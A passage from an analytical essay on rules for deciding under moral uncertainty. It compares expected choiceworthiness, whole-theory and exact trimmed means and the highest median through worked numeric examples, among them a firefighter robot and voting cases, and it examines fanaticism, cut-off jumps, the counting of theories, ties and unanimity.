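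The defender can win the contest if the fanatic can add theories with a total credence of at most k. The defender picks a framework with a single theory t, which keeps a credence of at least 1 − k, more than half, after the fanatic's additions. For any given action, the added theories that rate it lower than t does have a total credence of at most k, so the rule removes all of them from the bottom of the list. For the same reason, it removes those that rate the action higher from the top. An added theory that ties with t is listed either below or above it, so it is removed too. Only t is left for every action, so the ranking is still t's, and the trimmed mean is not k-fanatical.

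The same reasoning applies even if t never had all the credence. In any framework, a theory with a credence of at least 1 − k decides by itself, because all the others together fit within the share k that is trimmed from each end. At k = 0.1, extreme theories therefore can't override a theory with 90% of the credence. But the theories with the remaining 10% have no influence even if their evaluations are moderate. If 90% of a society slightly prefers one action and 10% considers it a serious wrong, the 10% don't affect the trimmed mean, whether the wrong is ten times or ten million times as large as the benefit.

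The defender can pick the same framework for the highest median. If the fanatic has less than half the credence, t has more than half, and a theory with more than half always provides the median. The highest median is therefore not fanatical at any level below one half.

### One safe framework is enough

The definition of k-fanatical requires a condition to hold in every framework, so a single exception shows that it is not met, but not that the fanatic fails in other frameworks. Szabo and colleagues show that the fanatic fails when the framework contains a single theory, but a person with a single theory is not morally uncertain. The theorem leaves nearly everything open about people who divide their credence among several theories.

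Other rules pass the same test but give little protection. One is to follow whichever theory has the most credence. If the defender picks a single theory and the fanatic adds less than half of the credence, the original theory still has the most, so this rule is not fanatical at any level below one half. But if a person divides her credence equally among 99 theories and then gives 2% to a new one, each of the original theories has just under 1%. The rule then follows the new theory, even if all 99 others disagree with it.

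A more contrived rule shows how weak the test is. It follows any theory that has more than half of the credence and applies MEC if no theory does. This rule also passes the test at every level below one half. But when no theory has a majority, a theory with a credence of one in a million can determine what the rule recommends, by the construction above.

The ordinary notion of fanaticism concerns individual decisions. Discussing the earlier work in their later paper, Szabo and Modgil describe a fanatical outcome as one in which a theory with low credence has an outsized effect on the aggregation. A rule that is not k-fanatical can still produce such outcomes. Finding out whether the trimmed mean does so requires examples with several theories.

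### How a tenth of the credence can overrule the rest

Suppose two moral theories each have a credence of 0.45, and action a is slightly better than action b according to both. The first, the generous theory, rates both actions near 100, and the second, the austere theory, rates both near 0. The remaining 0.10 goes to an extreme theory, according to which b is much better than a.

| | Credence | Action a | Action b |
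|---|---|---|---|
| Generous theory | 0.45 | 101 | 100 |
| Austere theory | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Extreme theory | 0.10 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Without the extreme theory, the generous and austere theories would have credence 0.5 each. Option a would then win by 51 to 50 under MEC and under every version of the trimmed mean that rescales.

Now include the extreme theory and apply exact trimming with k = 0.1. For action a, the extreme theory is at the bottom of the list and uses up the whole allowance there. The austere theory keeps its full 0.45. At the top there is no extreme evaluation to remove, so the rule cuts 0.10 from the generous theory and leaves 0.35. For action b, the extreme theory is at the top. The generous theory keeps its full 0.45, and the rule cuts the austere theory to 0.35. The scores are

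- action a: (0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 101) / 0.8 = 44.75
- action b: (0.35 × 0 + 0.45 × 100) / 0.8 = 56.25

Action b wins, although theories with 90% of the credence would rank the actions the other way. The extreme theory has a credence of exactly k, and its ranking is the overall ranking. It is therefore a dominant subset, which is consistent with the rule not being k-fanatical.

The rule trims the two evaluations of a million, as intended. But each of them uses part of the trimming allowance, and this changes which of the other evaluations the rule averages. As a result, it compares a mostly austere assessment of *a* with a mostly generous assessment of *b*.

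This takeover depends on the levels of the evaluations. If we subtract 100 from both of the generous theory's numbers, it gives a 1 and b 0, just like the austere theory. It still ranks a above b by one point, and under MEC the difference between the two actions is unchanged. Under exact trimming, however, a now scores 1 and b scores 0, whatever values the extreme theory assigns. This gives anyone who doubts that levels can be compared across theories a further reason for concern, because that comparison determines whether a tenth of the credence overrules the rest.

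### How little credence is needed

Let the extreme theory have a credence of ε, up to k, and let the generous and austere theories share the rest equally. Working through the cuts as before, b's lead over a under exact trimming is

100 · ε / (1 − 2k) − 1.

The 100 is the distance between the generous and austere levels, and the 1 is a's advantage under both theories. With k = 0.1, b wins once ε exceeds 0.8%. At a credence of 1%, for example, a scores 50.375 and b scores 50.625.

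With a credence below 0.8%, the extreme theory cannot reverse the choice in this framework, whatever numbers it contains. MEC has no such minimum credence. Exact trimming also limits b's lead to at most 11.5 points at a credence of 10%, whereas under MEC the lead has no limit. Trimming therefore weakens extreme theories, but one with a credence between 0.8% and 10%, which the cut-off was supposed to make harmless, can still reverse the choice.

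The formula implies that trimming more makes the problem worse. At k = 0.4 the extreme theory needs a credence of only 0.2%, because heavier trimming leaves a smaller stretch in the middle of the line, and a given shift then changes a larger part of it. As k approaches 0.5, the required credence approaches zero.

The highest median lies at this end of the scale, so it is fragile here. With the credences in the table, the running total for action a passes one half at the austere theory, which gives a median of 1. The total for action b passes one half at the generous theory, which gives a median of 100, so b wins. Without the extreme theory, a would have won by 1 to 0. Although no rule in the table of thresholds has a better entry than the highest median, an extreme theory with a credence of one in a million can still change its choice in this way if the other two theories are evenly matched.

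The theory that decides the outcome need not be extreme. *The strange "Majority Judgment"* (Laslier, 2018) criticises a voting system that elects the candidate with the highest median grade. In its example, 101 voters grade two candidates out of 20. Fifty voters give A 20 and B 11, another fifty give A 9 and B 0, and one voter gives A 9 and B 10. A hundred voters prefer A by nine points each, but B wins because A's median is 9 and B's is 10. Without the last voter, A's median would be 14.5 (midway between 9 and 20) and B's would be 5.5 (midway between 0 and 11), so A would win. That one voter, less than 1% of the electorate, forms a dominant subset while preferring B by only one point.

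Laslier also retells an example by the mathematician Warren Smith, based on the American presidential election of 2000.

| | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore's supporters (49%) | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Nader's supporters (3%) | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Bush's supporters (48%) | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Median | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Nader wins, and the overall ranking is the same as his supporters' ranking. Without them, Gore's median would be 20 and he would win easily. So 3% of the voters again dominate, in the sense that Szabo and colleagues define. Exact trimming with k = 0.1 avoids this, with Gore scoring 10.85, Bush 9.5 and Nader 3.15. A moderate cut-off can therefore do much better than the median, even though the median has the higher threshold in the theorems.

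Laslier explains such results by noting that a candidate's median is the lowest mark given by the half of the population that likes the candidate best. Choosing the highest median therefore means applying maximin after disregarding half of the population, possibly a different half for each candidate. In the example with 101 voters, the rule judges A by the lowest mark among the voters who like A most, and B by the lowest mark among those who like B most, which is the lone voter's 10.

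A small group can also change the decision without being dominant, and theorems about dominance do not cover such cases. In another of Laslier's examples, nine friends grade two restaurants. The median grade is "quite good" for A and "acceptable" for B, so they decide on A. Two latecomers arrive and grade A "excellent" and B "very good". A's median stays the same, but B's rises to "good", so the group has to go to B. The latecomers have reversed the ranking, but they are not a dominant subset because they graded A above B themselves.

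### Whole-theory trimming

Whole-theory trimming, the published method, keeps the extreme theory from deciding the example. The extreme theory has a credence of exactly 0.1, so the method removes it from the bottom of the list for a and from the top of the list for b. The generous and austere theories have too much credence for the method to remove, so they count in full for both actions, and after rescaling a wins by 51 to 50.

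This protection disappears if the theories are divided more finely. Suppose that the generous theory is a family of nine theories with a credence of 0.05 each, which agree about a and b but differ on other questions, and that the same is true of the austere theory. The rule can now remove two generous theories, with a total credence of 0.10, from the top of the list for a, and two austere ones from the bottom of the list for b. The surviving credences are the same as under exact trimming, so the scores are again 44.75 and 56.25, and b wins. The rule's choice therefore depends on how finely the theories are divided. Avoiding this dependence was one of the reasons to prefer MEC to following the most likely theory.

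Even without the division, whole-theory trimming withstands the extreme theory only because it is extreme. Replace it with a theory that has the same credence of 0.10 but gives a 2 and b 99. These numbers lie between the austere and the generous evaluations. The list for each action now has a theory with a credence of 0.45 at both ends, so the rule removes nothing:

- action a: 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.45 × 101 = 46.1
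- action b: 0.45 × 0 + 0.10 × 99 + 0.45 × 100 = 54.9

Action b now wins, even though the difference between the actions is only 97 points under the theory that favors it. It lost when the difference was two million. If credences represent shares of a society, a group that supports b would benefit from moderating its answers just enough to stay within the range of everyone else's.

Dominance is evidently not always objectionable. This last result falls under the definition, because the theory is dominant and has a credence of no more than k, but many people would not call it fanatical. The scores are the same as under MEC, and a theory on which the options differ by 97 points arguably deserves some weight against two on which they differ by one.

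### What trimming does guarantee

A weaker guarantee, the one that makes trimmed means resistant to bad data, holds in every framework, provided that the rule rescales the scores. Let D be any group of theories with a total credence of at most k. For an action a, let m(a) be the lowest evaluation that any theory outside D gives it, and M(a) the highest. Then, whatever evaluations the theories in D give,

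m(a) ≤ score(a) ≤ M(a).

The reason is the same as for bad data. Any theories that rate a outside this range belong to D, so they fit within the allowance at their end of the list and the rule removes them. The same is true of exact trimming. Unrescaled sums can fall outside the range, because the missing credence moves them towards zero.

Computer scientists have relied on this property for decades. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985) consider a network of computers that must settle on nearly the same number, for instance to synchronise their clocks, although up to t of them may be faulty and send anything. Each computer collects everyone's numbers, drops the t lowest and the t highest, and takes a kind of average of the rest. Dolev and colleagues prove that every remaining number lies within the range of the numbers from working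 computers. If a remaining number were below that range, the t numbers dropped from the bottom would be below it too, so more than t computers would have to be faulty.

In that setting only the range matters, because any number within it is an acceptable answer. But a person who has to act needs to know which of two actions scores higher, and their ranges can overlap. In the example with the generous and austere theories, a's range runs from 1 to 101 and b's from 0 to 100, and b scores higher even though the guarantee holds for both actions.

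Dolev and colleagues faced a similar problem. A faulty computer can send a low number to one working computer and a high number to another, much as the extreme theory gives a low number to a and a high one to b, so the working computers arrive at different averages. Dolev and colleagues prove that, if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty, these averages differ by at most half the spread between the working computers' previous numbers. The computers exchange their new numbers and repeat the procedure until the difference is negligible. Moral theories' evaluations do not change in response to each other, so trimming them leaves the initial gap in place.

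A sharper bound limits how large that gap can be. *Phocas* (2018), a paper on training machine-learning models when some of the incoming numbers may be arbitrary, contains a lemma about sorted lists in which q entries are arbitrary and the rest are genuine. If one removes more than q entries from each end, every remaining number lies between two genuine numbers that are q places apart when the genuine numbers are sorted by themselves. The arbitrary entries can therefore shift the selection by at most q places along the list of genuine numbers.

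The same idea applies to credences under exact trimming, where a theory with a credence of ε, up to k, can shift the selection by at most ε. In the example, a's score can therefore fall anywhere between 44.75 and 57.25, and b's anywhere between 43.75 and 56.25, depending on the extreme theory. These intervals are much narrower than the full ranges but still wide compared with the one-point gap between the actions.

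The range guarantee protects a ranking if the ranges do not overlap. If every theory outside D rates a higher than any theory outside D rates b, so that m(a) is greater than M(b), then a wins however the theories in D rate them. Suppose the robot considers several versions of utilitarianism, which rate the left room between −1.2 and −0.9 and the right room between −2.3 and −1.8. No group of other theories with a total credence of up to k can then make it choose the right room. The theorem rests on a framework with a single theory, which is the extreme case because each range is a single number.

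### Could the definition be stronger?

It is too easy for a rule not to be fanatical, but it would be too strict to demand that no group with a credence of at most k ever be dominant in any framework. Suppose we choose between two actions, a and b, by majority. Theories with 46% of the credence favour a, theories with 44% favour b, and one last theory with 10% also favours b, so b wins by 54% to 46%. The last theory is a dominant subset, because action a would have won without it. But it has only tipped a close vote, and some group must be able to do that under any reasonable rule.

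In the example with the generous and austere theories, the problem seems to be that theories with 90% of the credence agreed about a and b, yet the overall ranking went against them. A better requirement might be that whenever theories with a total credence of at least 1 − k rank one action above another, the overall ranking does so too. MEC violates this requirement in the robot's case, and the trimmed mean violates it in the examples above, with both exact and whole-theory trimming. Majority voting between two actions satisfies it but ignores stakes completely.

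With more actions, even this requirement can be impossible to meet. Suppose there are ten actions and ten theories, each with a credence of 0.1. The first theory ranks the actions in order from 1 to 10. The second starts with action 2 and puts action 1 last, the third starts with action 3 and ends with actions 1 and 2, and so on. Nine of the ten theories then rank action 1 above action 2, nine rank action 2 above action 3, and so on down to action 9 above action 10, but nine also rank action 10 above action 1. At k = 0.1, the overall ranking would have to match all these comparisons, which is impossible because they form a cycle. With n actions, a rule can satisfy the requirement in every framework only if k is smaller than 1/n.

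## Small credences, the cut-off and ties

At k = 0.1, a theory with 10% of the credence or less can lose all its influence on a decision. But whole-theory trimming still counts the theory in full for any action where enough other credence lies on both sides of it.

Suppose someone has to choose between telling a lie and staying silent. She puts most of her credence in two lenient theories and the rest in a strict theory that forbids lying.

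| | Credence | Lie | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lenient theory | 0.46 | 6 | 1 |
| Second lenient theory | 0.46 | 2 | 5 |
| Strict theory | 0.08 | −500 | 4 |

With k = 0.1, the rule drops the strict theory from the list for the lie because it is at the bottom, and the rescaled score is (0.46 × 6 + 0.46 × 2) / 0.92 = 4. In the list for silence, the strict theory is between the other two, so it counts, and the score is 0.46 × 1 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.46 × 5 = 3.08. The rule therefore favours the lie. The prohibition on lying, which is central to the strict theory, has no effect on the decision, while the theory's middling score for silence raises that option's total from 3 to 3.08. Under MEC, the −500 would have made silence win by 3.08 to −36.32.

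### The jump at the cut-off

Suppose that support for deontology grows in the city that the firefighter robot serves. As long as its credence is 0.10 or less, the rule with k = 0.1 removes it from both lists, and the robot goes left by a score of −1 to −2. At 0.11, deontology is too large to remove and counts in full:

- left room: 0.89 × (−1) + 0.11 × (−10,000) = −1,100.89
- right room: 0.89 × (−2) + 0.11 × (−1,000) = −111.78

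The robot now goes right. Raising the credence in deontology from 10% to 11% has taken it from having no effect on the choice to determining it alone. An electoral threshold has a similar but smaller effect when it gives a party no seats at 4.9% of the vote and a few at 5%.

Any rule that picks one option has to switch somewhere as credences change. MEC switches where the two options have equal scores, so near that point it matters little, by MEC's own measure, which one the robot chooses. Under whole-theory trimming, by contrast, the left room leads by one point at a credence of 0.10, but the right room leads by about 899 points just above 0.10 and by about 989 points at 0.11.

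Exact trimming has no such jump in its scores, because deontology's weight grows from zero as its credence rises above 0.10. At 0.10, the rule trims all of deontology's credence. When the credence is 0.11, trimming leaves 0.01, and the scores are −125.99 for the left room and −14.48 for the right. The stakes are so high, however, that the right room scores better as soon as deontology's credence passes about 0.1001, so exact trimming changes the robot's decision at almost the same point.

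Such a sharp boundary requires accurate credences. MacAskill and colleagues write that nothing in their book depends on the exact values, and that it would work just as well with imprecise ones. A person who puts her credence in deontology at "about a tenth" can apply MEC to the robot's case, because the right room wins at both 5% and 15%. Her estimate is too imprecise to determine the choice under the trimmed mean with k = 0.1. Shares of a society are not much easier to measure precisely. Szabo and Modgil assume that a machine's credences come from people's responses to simulated dilemmas, and a survey of a thousand people can easily miss the true share by one or two percentage points.

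The adjustments for context that Szabo and Modgil propose could also move a theory across the cut-off. In the burning hospital, their multiplier of 0.1 lowers utilitarianism's credence for the insulin room from 0.6 to about 0.13 after rescaling. They also describe a more cautious method, which takes the smaller of the multiplier and the original credence. This gives 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. Trimming with k = 0.15 would then remove utilitarianism from the insulin room's score under the first method but keep it under the second. The robot would save the patient either way, because the numbers in the example clearly favour that room. But Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people do or should adjust their credences in either way, so it would be uncomfortable if a closer decision depended on the programmer's choice of method.

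### How much credence a theory needs

For two theories, one can work out exactly when the smaller one takes over. Suppose that deontology gives both rooms lower numbers than utilitarianism does, and that its gap between the rooms is G times as large as utilitarianism's. Deontology then decides once its credence exceeds

- under MEC: 1 / (1 + G)
- under whole-theory trimming: k or 1 / (1 + G), whichever is larger
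- under exact trimming: k + (1 − 2k) / (1 + G)

Under the highest median, it needs half the credence, whatever G is. The table gives the figures for k = 0.1 and three versions of deontology: the original, one that gives the left room −20 and the right room −10, and one that gives them −11 and −10.

| Size of deontology's gap | MEC | Whole-theory trimming | Exact trimming | Highest median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
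| 9,000 times utilitarianism's | 0.011% | 10% | 10.009% | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 10% | 17.3% | 50% |
| the same | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In a city of a million people, 112 deontologists are enough to direct the robot under MEC. Directing it takes 100,001 deontologists under whole-theory trimming, 100,089 under exact trimming and 500,000 under the highest median.

The second row shows that exact trimming also makes it harder for moderate theories to prevail. Ten times the stakes is a modest difference between moral theories, and under MEC a theory with such stakes needs 9.1% of the credence to prevail. Exact trimming nearly doubles this, while whole-theory trimming hardly changes it. The increase follows from the formula, in which exact trimming's takeover point is a weighted average of MEC's and the median's, with weights of 1 − 2k and 2k. At k = 0.1, it is a fifth of the way from MEC's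 to the median's, whether the theory is moderate or extreme.

These figures hold only for two theories that keep the same order in both lists. When the framework includes a generous and an austere theory, as in the earlier example, an extreme theory with less than 1% of the credence can reverse a choice under exact trimming.

### Choosing k

Szabo and colleagues favour a moderate k but leave the choice of value to future work. (In the version they posted online, the remark about future work has "Median" where they seem to mean "Mean", since the highest median has no cut-off to choose.) Szabo and Modgil do not choose a value either. They use MEC as their main rule because it is the standard one in the literature, and they list fanaticism among the problems they have not addressed.

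A moderate value of k avoids the problems at both extremes. With k at 0.001, a theory held by two people in a thousand could still determine what the robot does. With k near 0.5, the rule ignores almost everything except the middle of each list. Between these extremes, the choice depends on how large a minority one is willing to leave without influence when it disagrees sharply with everyone else. For a machine that acts for the public, this is a political question on which the groups concerned have opposing interests. If deontology has 11% of the support, its followers will want k to be 0.10 and their opponents will want it to be 0.11. Someone who sets k after seeing the credences can choose which side wins, which is a good reason to fix it beforehand.

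Often, though, the decision-maker does not need an exact value of k. Under whole-theory trimming, the scores change only when k becomes large enough to remove another theory. The example with five theories and actions a and b therefore has only five cases to check. The scores below are rescaled.

| Cut-off k | Theories removed | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | none | −42.35 | 2.25 |
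| from 0.05 to just below 0.10 | 1 | 8.05 | 2.37 |
| from 0.10 to just below 0.20 | 1 and 5 | 3.12 | 2.18 |
| from 0.20 to just below 0.40 | 1, 2 and 5 | 4.86 | 2.43 |
| 0.40 or more | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Action a wins at every cut-off from 0.05 upwards, so two people who disagree about whether k should be 0.1 or 0.3 can still agree about what to do. Under exact trimming, a overtakes b at a cut-off of about 0.047. Action a's score moves up and down as k rises, because the rule removes a very low number first, then a high one, then another low one. A higher cut-off does not consistently favour cautious or bold actions.

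This check helps only if all the cut-offs one finds reasonable give the same answer. When deontology has a credence of 0.11, the robot goes right at k = 0.10 and left at k = 0.12, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which cut-off is better.

### Several small theories at the same end

Small theories that gather at the same end of a list have to share one allowance. Suppose the robot's utilitarianism has a credence of 0.85, and three versions of deontology have 0.05 each. The first gives the rooms −10,000 and −1,000, as before. The second gives them −8,000 and −900, and the third −6,000 and −800. With k = 0.1, the rule removes the first two versions from the bottom of both lists, which uses up the allowance. The third stays, with its full credence of 0.05:

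- left room: (0.85 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−6,000)) / 0.90 = −334.28
- right room: (0.85 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−800)) / 0.90 = −46.33

The robot goes right, although each version of deontology has only half the credence that the rule can remove. Exact trimming gives the same decision because it also leaves 0.05 for the third version. Anyone choosing k therefore has to consider the combined credence of all the theories that are extreme in the same direction. Without the third version, the other two would have lost all influence. All three would also have lost it if one of them had been at the top of both lists, where a separate allowance applies.

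Whole-theory trimming can also leave much of the allowance unused. Suppose the allowance is 0.10 and the two theories at the bottom of a list have credences of 0.02 and 0.09. If the theory with 0.02 gives the lower number, the rule removes it and then stops, because removing the next one would bring the total to 0.11. The theory with 0.09 therefore counts in full. If their positions are reversed, the rule removes the theory with 0.09 and keeps the one with 0.02. Exact trimming leaves 0.01 of their combined credence in both cases.

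A theory with a large credence at the end of a list even keeps the rule from removing the small ones next to it. If a theory with a credence of 0.15 gives an action −10,000, the rule cannot remove it and so never reaches a theory with a credence of 0.01 that gives the action −9,999. The small theory adds little harm here, because if it gave the action less than −10,000, it would move to the end of the list and the rule would remove it.

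### One theory or two

How one counts theories can change the result of whole-theory trimming even in the robot's simple case. Suppose deontology has a credence of 0.12 and gives the left room −20 and the right room −10. Utilitarianism has the other 0.88 and gives them −1 and −2 as usual, and k is again 0.1. Counted as one theory, deontology exceeds the allowance and stays:

- left room: 0.12 × (−20) + 0.88 × (−1) = −3.28
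- right room: 0.12 × (−10) + 0.88 × (−2) = −2.96

The robot goes right. Now suppose a philosopher points out that deontology comes in two versions, which differ on some question that has nothing to do with fires. Each gets a credence of 0.06, and both evaluate the rooms exactly as before. The rule removes one version and keeps the other:

- left room: 0.06 × (−20) + 0.88 × (−1) = −2.08
- right room: 0.06 × (−10) + 0.88 × (−2) = −2.36

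The robot goes left. Nobody has changed their mind about what it should do. Rescaling the scores does not change the result, because both are sums over 0.94 of the credence.

| | Deontology as one theory | Deontology as two versions |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | right | right |
| Whole-theory trimming | right | left |
| Exact trimming | left | left |

Exact trimming gives the rooms −1.475 and −2.2 whether the two versions are counted as one theory or two, because versions with the same evaluations take up the same stretch of the line as a single theory. Under whole-theory trimming, splitting a theory never increases the credence it keeps for an action and often reduces it. Supporters of a minority view therefore have a reason to present it as a single theory, and their opponents have a reason to emphasize its internal disagreements.

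There is rarely an obvious right way to count theories. MacAskill and colleagues usually speak of complete moral theories, but they allow a "theory" to be a partly specified view, or a single consideration such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Szabo and Modgil mention three kinds of utilitarianism. Act utilitarians calculate the consequences of each action. Rule utilitarians follow rules that promote well-being when people generally keep to them. Two-level utilitarians follow such rules but calculate consequences where no rule applies. A person with some credence in all three could reasonably count them as one theory or three.

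The same difficulty troubles My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory has the most credence. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule, proposed a criterion. Two views are versions of the same theory if and only if one is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a realistic person would then have a tiny credence in every theory, even her favourite. Their example is Tracy, who is nearly certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She does not know exactly how much more they matter, and in rare cases this makes a difference to what she should do. Her 98% therefore divides into 98 versions with 1% each. Utilitarianism, with 2%, becomes her favourite theory and decides, although she is almost certain that it is wrong.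 (In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson himself argues against the rule for a different reason. In some cases it prescribes a series of choices that every theory the person takes seriously considers worse, in expected moral value, than the opposite choices.)

The trimmed mean handles Tracy's case better. If every version of prioritarianism gives one option about 4 and the other about 6, the scores stay close to 4 and 6, because the rule removes at most a tenth of the credence from each end and utilitarianism's 2% either drops out or counts for very little. However one counts theories, whole-theory trimming removes between nothing and k at each end, so the counting affects only the ends of the list. That is enough to change the result in a close decision, as with the two versions of deontology.

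The criterion that Gustafsson and Torpman proposed would not suit the trimmed mean anyway, because it depends only on what theories prescribe. The generous and the austere theory from the earlier example both prefer action a, but one gives it 101 and the other 1. If their prescriptions always matched, the criterion would merge them, and it would be unclear which number the merged theory should give a. One could instead treat two versions as the same theory only if they match in the number they give each possible action. But then any uncertainty about an exact weight, like Tracy's, would divide a theory into a great many theories, each with a tiny credence. If one divides all the theories this finely, whole-theory trimming gives nearly the same result as exact trimming.

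A parallel debate concerns gambles with very unlikely outcomes. In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) compares several ways of ignoring such outcomes. Naive discounting ignores every outcome whose probability is below a threshold. A *Summary* of her work on the far future explains why this is arbitrary. Human extinction from an asteroid on one particular day in January 2055 is unlikely enough to ignore, while extinction from a pandemic at some point this century may not be, and we have no rule for how specific the description should be. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, treating outcomes of equal value as the same outcome may not help, because every second that passes could add a little value to the world and so create a new outcome. Tail discounting avoids the problem by ignoring the best and worst outcomes up to a small probability at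 each end, however finely one describes them. Exact trimming similarly removes a fixed share of the credence, however one counts the theories.

### Equal evaluations

When two theories give an action the same number, the published definition does not specify their order in the list, which matters if their credences differ. Suppose theories with credences of 0.05 and 0.30 both give an action −100, a third theory with credence 0.65 gives it 10, and k is 0.1.

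- If the theory with 0.05 comes first, the rule removes it and then stops. The rescaled score is (0.30 × (−100) + 0.65 × 10) / 0.95 = −24.74.
- If the theory with 0.30 comes first, the rule cannot remove anything. The score is 0.35 × (−100) + 0.65 × 10 = −28.5.

An alternative action that all three theories rate −26 would lose in the first case and win in the second. A computer program would have to pick some order, perhaps the one in which someone happened to enter the theories. Such ties will be common if the evaluations come from a survey with a scale of, say, one to ten.

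There are two simple remedies. The first is exact trimming, which does not need to order the tied theories because it removes 0.1 of the credence behind the −100 whichever theory that credence belongs to. The score is then (0.25 × (−100) + 0.55 × 10) / 0.8 = −24.38. The second is to keep whole-theory trimming but remove theories with equal evaluations either all together or not at all. The two theories have a combined credence of 0.35, which is too large to remove, so the score is −28.5.

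The block method also handles the two identical versions of deontology. It groups them together, so the robot goes right whether they are counted as one theory or two. But this works only if their numbers are exactly equal. Suppose the second version gives the rooms −20.001 and −10.001 instead of −20 and −10. The versions no longer form a block, the rule removes the second one, and the robot goes left. It seems unreasonable for a thousandth of a point to reverse the decision when the versions still agree about which room is better and by how much. Exact trimming avoids this problem because a tiny change in an evaluation changes its scores by only a tiny amount.

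### Small theories as tie-breakers

Sometimes it seems right for a theory with very little credence to decide. Szabo and colleagues themselves give a case in which two theories, each with a credence of 0.495, take exactly opposite views of the robot's rooms, and a third has the remaining 0.01.

| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.495 | −1 | −2 |
| Second theory | 0.495 | −2 | −1 |
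| Third theory | 0.01 | −1 | 0 |

The first two theories cancel out, and the third favours the right room. Szabo and colleagues consider it reasonable for the third theory to decide the choice, as it does under MEC, where the right room wins by −1.485 to −1.495. The stakes are not large, since the third theory, like the others, rates the rooms one point apart.

With k = 0.1, their own rule does not reliably give this answer. In the list for the right room, the third theory's 0 is at the top, so the rule removes it. In the list for the left room, the third theory ties with the first at −1. If the third theory is listed above the first, the rule removes it there too. If it is listed below, the trimming does not get past the first theory, and the third one stays. The result then depends on whether one rescales.

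| | Left room | Right room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | −1.495 | −1.485 | right |
| Whole-theory trimming, third theory above the first, rescaled | −1.5 | −1.5 | tie |
| Whole-theory trimming, third theory below the first, unrescaled | −1.495 | −1.485 | right |
| Whole-theory trimming, third theory below the first, rescaled | −1.495 | −1.5 | left |
| Exact trimming | −1.494 | −1.494 | tie |
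| Highest median | −1 | −1 | tie |

The fourth row is the strangest, because the third theory prefers the right room but including it makes the robot go left. Its −1 for the left room is kept and raises that room's average slightly above the other two theories' −1.5, while its 0 for the right room is trimmed. The block method leads to the same choice, because the first and third theories together have too much credence to remove from the left room's list.

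This is a drawback of protecting decisions against small extreme theories by removing the ends of each list. The rule depends on position and credence, so it does not distinguish a theory that would override all the others from one that would only settle a tie between them. A tie-breaking theory is not trimmed away if its numbers are moderate. If the third theory gave the left room −1.9 and the right room −1.1, it would lie between the other two in both lists. The right room would then win under MEC, the highest median and every version of the trimmed mean, even though the third theory would prefer it by 0.8 of a point instead of one.

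A tie probably does no harm in a single fire, since the robot can go either way. But a rule that permits both options can permit odd combinations of choices over time. MacAskill and colleagues describe John, who divides his credence equally between a view that supports abortion rights and a radical view that opposes abortion. If he may do whatever either view permits, he may try to sabotage abortion clinics on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday.

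Gustafsson and Torpman break some ties under My Favourite Theory by turning to the second favourite theory, then the third, and so on, when the favourite permits all the options. A user of the trimmed mean could similarly turn to MEC whenever the trimmed scores are equal. With exact trimming, this would send the robot to the right room, as Szabo and colleagues want. An extreme theory could then also decide a tie, but this is easier to accept when the options are tied on the rest of the evidence.

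The remedy works only for perfect ties. If the second theory gives the right room −1.01 instead of −1, exact trimming scores the right room at −1.499 and the left room at −1.494, so the robot goes left. MEC would still favour the right room, by −1.490 to −1.495, but it isn't applied because there is no tie.

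## Unanimous preferences and indifferent theories

If every theory in which a person has credence rates action a above action b, she should presumably choose a, because b is the worse choice whichever of them is right. Philosophers and economists call this requirement the weak Pareto principle, or unanimity. It comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, and few people in that field dispute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts it among the least contentious of the standard conditions, and d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, call it the least controversial of the principles they group with it.

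MEC respects unanimity, because raising every number in a weighted average raises the average. Maximin does too, because if every theory ranks option *a* above option *b*, the theory that gives *a* its lowest number gives *b* an even lower one. Whole-theory trimming, the method that Szabo and colleagues published, can violate unanimity with or without rescaling.

### How an action that every theory prefers can lose

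In the following case, all three theories prefer a, and k is 0.15.

| | Credence | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Theory 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Theory 3 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 9.4 |

Theories 1 and 3 are at the two ends of the list for a, so the rule removes both. In the list for b, theory 1 is again at the bottom and goes. But theory 3 now comes next, and removing it as well would take the total to 0.20. Theory 2 is at the top and is too large to remove. Without rescaling, the scores are

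- action a: 0.8 × 10 = 8.0
- action b: 0.1 × 9.4 + 0.8 × 9.5 = 8.54

Action b wins only because its score sums over more of the credence. Dividing each score by the credence left after trimming gives 10 for a and 9.49 for b, so action a wins. This fix does not work in the next case, where k is 0.22.

| | Credence | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.20 | 1 | −1 |
| Theory 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
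| Theory 3 | 0.55 | 10 | 9.9 |

Theory 2 is at the bottom of the list for a, and its credence of 0.25 is more than the allowance, so the rule removes nothing. Theory 1 is at the bottom of the list for b, and the rule removes it. The rescaled scores are

- action a: 0.20 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.55 × 10 = 5.7
- action b: (0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.55 × 9.9) / 0.80 = 6.65

Action b wins again, although every theory prefers a. Without rescaling, b would have scored 5.32 and lost, so each version of whole-theory trimming fails in a case where the other succeeds.

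Theory 1 could give b −1,000,000 instead of −1, and b would still score 6.65. Ignoring such a number may be reasonable when it would let a small theory override all the others. But here the other theories also rank b lower, and the rule still chooses b, which is a catastrophe by theory 1's valuation.

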